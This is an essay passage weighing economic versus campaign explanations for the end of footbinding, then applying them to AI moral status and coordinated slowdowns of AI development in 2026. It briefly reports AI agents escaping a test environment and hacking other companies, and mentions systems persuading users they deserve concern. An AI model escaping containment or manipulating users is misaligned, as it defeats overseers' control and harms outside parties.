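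A ban might also have led women to unbind. Across the survey, 85 percent of the women who knew of a ban had unbound their feet before 1949, compared with 77 percent of those who didn't know of one, but many of the women who unbound later bound their feet again. In two Yunnan counties where the researchers were confident that the unbinding was permanent, they found no significant relationship between knowing of a ban and unbinding. But in the larger county, the figures were 75 and 58 percent. With only 114 women, that gap could be due to chance, but the result is weak evidence that the ban had no effect.

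### How much can handwork explain?

Bossen and Gates used few controls beyond birth year, so their ratio could reflect other differences between families. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips reanalyzed largely the same interviews with more controls, including county, birth year, wealth and education. They report that girls who did commercial handwork were 1.24 times as likely to have bound feet in the eleven provinces outside Sichuan, and 1.05 times as likely in Sichuan. This appears to directly contradict Bossen and Gates's figure for Sichuan, which is 2.519.

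Most of the contradiction comes from comparing odds with probabilities. The odds are the number of girls with bound feet divided by the number without. If 88 percent of girls who do no paid handwork have bound feet, their odds are about 7.3 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.65 gives about 12 to 1, or 92 percent. The odds rise by 65 percent, but the probability rises by only about 5 percent because it was already close to 100 percent.

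That is roughly the situation in Sichuan. The coefficients in Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips's regressions correspond to odds ratios of about 1.6 both in Sichuan and in the other provinces. This effect is smaller than Bossen and Gates found, as one would expect after adding controls. The Sichuan result is more secure, because when Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips repeatedly resampled their data, the effect of commercial handwork remained clear there but was no longer quite significant in the other provinces.

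A bigger problem is that an effect of this size is too small to end footbinding by itself. Suppose that 90 percent of the girls in a county have bound feet and all of them do paid handwork, which then disappears. Dividing their odds of having bound feet by 1.6 leaves about 85 percent with bound feet. Bossen and Gates's larger ratio of 2.144 leaves about 81 percent, but the actual rate in the villages fell nearly to zero.

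Two explanations could resolve this problem. The survey may understate the effect, partly because some women counted thread they had swapped with neighbors as household use. Or the loss of handwork may have persuaded a few families to stop footbinding, which made stopping safer for the families whose children might marry theirs. The second explanation adds an economic trigger to Mackie's convention account.

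The ages at which girls worked also fit the economic explanation poorly. The median girl in the survey learned to spin at about eleven, some six years after binding usually began. This gap doesn't refute the explanation, because Bossen and Gates say that girls began productive work at about seven, and a small child could wind thread before she could spin it. But it still implies that mothers inflicted the worst years of pain well before most of the income arrived.

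If binding was a way to make girls work, girls with bound feet should also have produced more than other girls. Among the 137 cotton spinners with complete data, they produced neither more nor less. In one county the researchers found higher output, an estimated 250 to 320 grams a day for girls with bound feet and no schooling. Girls enslaved on Thomas Jefferson's plantations averaged 217 grams on similar wheels. So binding may have served to force girls to work in some places, but there is no sign that it generally did.

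Lin Jiao, who reviewed Bossen and Gates's book in 2018, accepts that industry helped to end footbinding but not that mothers bound their daughters to make them work. Mothers may sincerely have believed that binding was necessary for marriage and welcomed the fact that it kept their daughters sitting still as a side effect. Because the study did not include marriage as a variable, it cannot show which reason was stronger.

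### Shepherd's contrary cases

The anthropologist John Shepherd argues in *Footbinding as Fashion* (2018) that binding was a standard of respectability and that families who ignored it lost status. *Bound for better things?* (Cheung 2019) reports that in Taiwan Shepherd found footbinding no more common in dry-farming areas, where bound feet should have been less of a handicap, than in wet-rice areas. His figures for Hebei province show no link between how much handwork a place sold and how common binding was there, but they are too coarse to show much about individual families.

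Another review of *Footbinding as Fashion* (2020), in the *Journal of Asian Studies*, points out that handwork could explain footbinding in Sichuan and Yunnan even if it doesn't in Taiwan. Shepherd was also writing mainly about the custom at its height, and the reasons families kept binding in 1800 may not explain why they stopped in 1920.

His interviews partly support Appiah's account. Mackerras (2020), reviewing *Footbinding as Fashion*, reports that women from all over China repeatedly mentioned wanting respect and fearing ridicule. Fear of ridicule had kept families binding long before Kang complained that footbinding made China ridiculous, so the reformers needed people to care what a different audience thought, which must have been hard among villagers who had never met a foreigner.

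### Binding as an investment in marriage

*The Economic Motives for Foot-binding* (Fan and Wu 2020) combines marriage and work in one model. From the Song dynasty on, a talented man from any family could rise through the civil examinations, but a woman could rise only by marrying. Husbands therefore came to differ more in status than wives did, and families competed harder for good husbands by binding their daughters' feet.

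In the model, binding costs a family β/*F*, where *F* is the family's wealth and β measures how much useful work bound feet prevent. Suppose the better marriage is worth 0.8, a rich family has an *F* of 2, and a poor one has an *F* of 1. If β is 1, binding costs the rich family 0.5 and the poor family 1, so only the rich family binds. Where girls spin cotton instead of planting rice, β might be 0.6. The costs then fall to 0.3 and 0.6, so both families bind.

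Fan and Wu tested this with county records from the Republican period. An increase of one standard deviation in a county's logged quota of successful examination candidates raised the probability that footbinding was prevalent there by 8.5 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation increase in the land's suitability for rice relative to wheat lowered that probability by 9.8 points, and one in its suitability for cotton raised it by 19.7 points.

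The cotton result also fits Bossen and Gates's account, but for a different reason. They argue that binding made a girl more productive, while Fan and Wu argue that it always reduced the labor she could do, though by less when the work was done sitting down. The spinners who produced neither more nor less with bound feet fit Fan and Wu's account better.

The model explains the decline less well. The change seems to have begun among the upper classes of the large cities, whereas the model predicts that poor families would stop binding first if factory thread pushed girls out of spinning and into work that needed sound feet, because β would rise. The court abolished the examinations in 1905, which should have weakened the marriage motive for upper-class families, but Fan and Wu tested only where binding was common and did not test the timing of its decline.

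### The exchange between Gates and Mackie

Hill Gates, Bossen's coauthor, sent Mackie some of her unpublished work shortly before his 1996 article went to press, and he answered it in a footnote. Her respondents almost never remembered direct propaganda against footbinding. She concluded that the reform societies had little to do with its end, except perhaps in the cities or among the elite, and that cheap factory goods had displaced the work girls did at home.

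Mackie replied that Gates's findings complement his theory. She found that binding was necessary for a proper marriage and that it ended quickly wherever it ended. Families openly weighed a daughter's marriage prospects against the need for heavy labor, as he would expect. He also saw signs in her work that the societies and the elite had influenced villagers indirectly. Footbinding also disappeared for good, while other customs concerning women changed unevenly.

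He is right that the two can fit together. In the earlier numerical example, binding is worth 2*x* to a family and natural feet 10*x* − 4, so the market tips at 50 percent. If cheap thread lowers the value of binding by 1, the market tips at 37.5 percent, and a group of 40 percent who have pledged would be enough. But in a village with no pledges, a family acting alone still gets −4 from natural feet, so no family will stop binding until the lost handwork is worth more than 4. Gates's evidence is about villages of this kind, where Mackie's societies add little to the explanation.

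Several kinds of evidence could distinguish the accounts. If handwork was decisive, binding should have ended when factory thread reached the local market, whether or not anyone had campaigned there, and revived wherever war cut off the supply and made spinning profitable again. If the marriage convention was decisive, families who married into the same villages should have stopped together, even those whose daughters still earned money by spinning, and a later rise in the price of thread should not have brought binding back. The extra five years of binding among textile earners support the handwork account, unless those girls lived in separate marriage markets.

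Appiah's account implies that literati families were the first to stop footbinding, soon after the defeats of 1895 and 1900, even in towns where handwork still paid well. Family genealogies and letters that recorded what literati men demanded of their sons' brides would test this better than interviews with village women. The accounts are hardest to tell apart in the coastal cities, because mills, campaigns and bans all arrived there within about twenty years.

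## How the case is used in arguments about AI

Writers on AI rarely cite footbinding and almost never discuss it in detail. The main exception is a 2022 study by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who wanted to know how far economic change, rather than campaigning, drives moral progress. Hadshar asked this partly to judge how to approach digital sentience, the possibility that some AI systems have experiences such as suffering.

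### Hadshar's verdict

Hadshar concluded that the campaign against footbinding probably hastened its decline in the cities by years, and possibly by decades. The timing in the villages would probably have been much the same without the campaign, because the reformers worked mainly through writing and city meetings, and 87 percent of the women in the village survey were illiterate. Hadshar thought economic change made the custom's decline in the first half of the twentieth century close to inevitable. Even if the handwork explanation is wrong, factories would have ended footbinding some decades later, because employers would have preferred women who could stand and walk comfortably.

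Hadshar acknowledges spending about a week on this work, relying on secondary sources, and being unable to read Chinese or fully assess the statistics. Calling the end of footbinding "close to inevitable" seems too strong, because the measured effect of handwork is too small to justify it alone, and the point about factories is a guess, since very few women worked in them at the time.

Hadshar adds that a campaign that only hastens an inevitable change could still matter a great deal if society is about to lock in its values, or fix them for a very long time. Suppose people would come to care about the welfare of AI systems in 2050 without a campaign and in 2043 with one. If lock-in happens in 2045, the campaign determines whether that concern is locked in. If it happens in 2060, the campaign gains seven years of better treatment, and if it happens in 2035, the campaign gains nothing. The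 argument therefore depends heavily on when lock-in happens, which nobody knows.

In one of several objections, a reader asked whether the campaign was about morality at all. The reader quoted a paper arguing that reformers acted out of national shame under colonial pressure, while women with bound feet were the custom's strongest defenders. Hadshar agreed that the motives were mixed, but replied that many girls had resisted being bound, and that sparing later girls affected more people than unbinding grown women did. The objection is somewhat relevant to AI, because a campaign that succeeds for reasons unrelated to its intended beneficiaries may help them only by luck, and a failure to help them would be harder to notice if they were AI systems.

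The same reader compared footbinding to making children practice musical instruments, and asked how likely a campaign against that would be to succeed without economic forces behind it. Hadshar thinks campaigns make more difference where economic change isn't undermining a practice, but are also less likely to succeed there. Another reader thought the study neglected status. Hadshar cited the survey finding that bound feet rarely brought a wealthier husband. This only partly answers the objection, because families can need a custom to stay respectable even if it doesn't raise their status.

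### Fast change argued from other examples

Most people who argue that norms around AI could shift quickly don't mention footbinding. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo et al., 2025) argues that a norm gathers momentum as it spreads, so societies often change in jumps. It adds that governments sometimes lead, as when new laws changed informal norms about social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) uses the example of smoking in public, where informal disapproval helped to quickly change what people thought was acceptable.

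These examples support the general claim that norms can tip, but they don't show that norms about AI will tip, or in which direction. AI also changes much faster than norms usually form, as Baronchelli (2023) points out in *Shaping New Norms for AI*. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), a review that is not about AI, treats the end of footbinding as a classic case of sudden change, but the change took about thirty years in northern and central China, compared with the four years that ChatGPT has existed.

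### Moral status

An AI system would have moral status if its interests counted morally for their own sake. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* gives a probability of about 70 percent that such systems are possible. According to the essay, substantial protections for them are hard to imagine in today's politics, but the political climate could change rapidly. The change might come from AI systems that persuade people on a large scale, an incident that brought the topic into national politics, or advocacy by the leading AI companies.

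None of these would work like the marriage market, because a person who starts to treat AI systems considerately doesn't need anyone else to do the same. A company might want its rivals to bear the same costs, but that is an ordinary problem of competition. The nearest equivalent may be AI companions. If enough people believed that their companions mattered morally, and chose friends and partners who agreed, consideration for AI systems could become a condition of acceptance in some circles. This is speculation, and such sorting could just as easily produce two hostile camps, since the essay also predicts that the topic will become politically divisive.

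A more basic difference is that, in Mackie's account, parents wanted a way to stop binding their daughters' feet, while most companies and users do not want to stop using AI systems as they do now. They would first have to be persuaded that the systems can be harmed, whereas Chinese mothers already knew that binding hurt.

Compliance would also be hard to check, whereas a prospective mother-in-law could see whether a girl's feet were bound. An auditor could confirm that a company had kept a specific promise, such as preserving its old models, but not whether this benefited the models. Complaints from the systems would be weak evidence of mistreatment. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* points out that efforts to make AI more persuasive may lead systems to convince users that the systems deserve moral concern, whether or not they do.

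Economic pressure probably favors continued use of AI systems. Girls' handwork was losing its value as footbinding declined, whereas the work of AI systems is becoming more valuable. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Protections that cost companies little might be adopted despite this pressure. A campaign for protections that seriously limited what companies could do with their systems would have to overcome it without the economic help that footbinding's opponents may have had.

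Meanwhile, some states are moving in the opposite direction. A reader commenting on *The stakes of AI moral status* notes that Idaho and Utah already have laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. Legal personhood is separate from moral status, but a movement for AI protections would have to start by undoing such laws.

### From moral stigma to an open letter

The case applies differently to restraint in AI development. In 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted that job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-enabled violence would provoke a moral backlash, and that stigma could slow the field more than regulation would, as talented people left and investors withdrew. He described something like a marriage market, in which AI researchers would become undateable, their spouses would divorce them and their parents would disown them.

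The pressure that built up by 2026 looks quite different. Axios describes a campaign that outside critics once led and that founders and chief scientists of the leading companies now increasingly champion. The technology itself was mostly what alarmed them. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, thought in 2023 that a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By September 2026, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wanted the whole industry to slow down. If this resembles anything in the history of footbinding, it is Appiah's literati, a respected elite that changed its mind, rather than outcasts shamed into stopping. But the literati worried about ridicule, while Amodei says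 he is worried about a catastrophe.

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier." *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. The tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

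### Coordination game or prisoner's dilemma?

In the letter reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories write that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but it could also be a coordination game, since slowing down alone is the worst outcome in both. It is a prisoner's dilemma only if a company would still want to race after the others had slowed.

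An example with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Suppose each of two companies gains 10 by getting ahead, loses 10 by falling behind, and loses 200 in a catastrophe. The first company to race adds either 3 or 8 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and the second adds another 2.

| Outcome for one company | First racer adds 3 points | First racer adds 8 points |
|---|---|---|
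| Both slow down | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 4 | −6 |
| Both race | −10 | −20 |
| It slows down alone | −16 | −26 |

At 3 points, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 8 points, each does best by matching the other, so it is a coordination game. The switch happens at 5 points, where the extra risk cancels the gain from being ahead. A frightening incident could turn the dilemma into a coordination game by raising executives' estimate of the risk, much as education campaigns changed the payoffs in Mackie's model.

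The best argument that AI development is a coordination game is that a catastrophe would also hurt the company that caused it, and that at least one developer talks as if it agrees. An article in Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish company would have no reason to follow through. Coordination would also require bringing together only a few companies, compared with the millions of families who bound their daughters' feet.

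One argument for treating AI development as a prisoner's dilemma is that each company that slows down increases the reward for any company that keeps going, whereas in a marriage market each family that stops binding makes natural feet a more attractive choice for the rest. Companies can also easily misstate what they expect to do, and the developers who doubt the danger most have the strongest reason to race. One of them may be enough to ruin the agreement, and by continuing to race it could put everyone at risk, while a family that kept binding after the others had stopped mainly harmed its own daughter.

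The second case seems stronger for now, especially between countries. Its weakest point may be the assumption that a slowdown in America would give China the lead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that domestic limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to make use of. If that is right, a foreign holdout would gain less by racing. Among the few leading American companies, the situation could be closer to a coordination game, provided that each could check what the others were doing.

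### Are the 2026 proposals pledges?

"Pacing the Frontier" is a petition and shares little with a pledge association except a public list of names. Members of an association promised to change what they did in their own families, while the letter's signatories promised nothing about their own work, and most of them could not have slowed their employers down anyway. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 signed anonymously, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. That is reasonable for people who fear for their jobs, but it means nobody could hold them to a promise if they made one.

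*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) proposes a contract that might remedy the fear of signing alone. It keeps signatures private until enough people have signed, then publishes all the names at once. If too few sign, nobody learns who did. In Cashman's worked example, conditions must reach 0.643 on an index before people will speak openly, but only 0.618 before they will sign the contract. The gain is modest, and signing costs can eliminate it. The idea resembles Mackie's critical group, though Cashman's signatories commit themselves only to a statement. A pledge to slow AI development would still need someone to check whether the companies kept it.

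The letter also has no equivalent of the promise about sons, which gave girls with natural feet someone to marry. Recruitment could provide one. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in it. If enough researchers refused to work for any company that would not slow down when its rivals did, a company that kept racing would lose the people it needs. Recruitment is the closest thing in AI to a marriage market, but so far it rewards good practices at companies that are still racing. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example also draws other companies into the race to build more powerful AI.

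Amodei's main proposals in November are closer to a ban than to a pledge. He outlined legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside each company. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. He opposes a general pause. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reason for wanting a law: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Someone who thought the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, where promises need enforcement, would reason this way.

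Footbinding inspectors never found a way to stop people from complying only during visits. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have continuous access, like employees, and Anthropic has begun to admit them voluntarily. It has also delayed training its next model by six weeks. In taking these steps alone, Anthropic resembles a single family that leaves its daughter's feet unbound and hopes the neighbors will follow. The accord that the leading companies signed at the White House on September 29 looks more like a pledge association, because rivals made a public commitment together. But it is voluntary, and VandeHei and Allen found no real enforcement two months later.

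David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning rules that suit large companies because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. Karpf had already noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Sacks's charge is plausible for some rules, and it points to a real difference between the plan and the pledge associations, whose members placed burdens only on themselves. But it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, and safety advocates reply that small models carry risks too, especially when anyone can download and modify them.

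Sacks's own advice comes closer to a pledge. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September Sacks told the companies to slow down themselves and ask for nothing in return. Any company could do that alone if it accepted the risk of falling behind, but agreeing to do it together might break the law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the companies that working with competitors on safety could bring antitrust scrutiny, and the Lawfare article treats a joint pause as the hardest case. Amodei likewise says that some forms of coordination will need the government's help. AI companies may therefore need permission before they can make the kind of promise that parents in a pledge association could simply make to one another.
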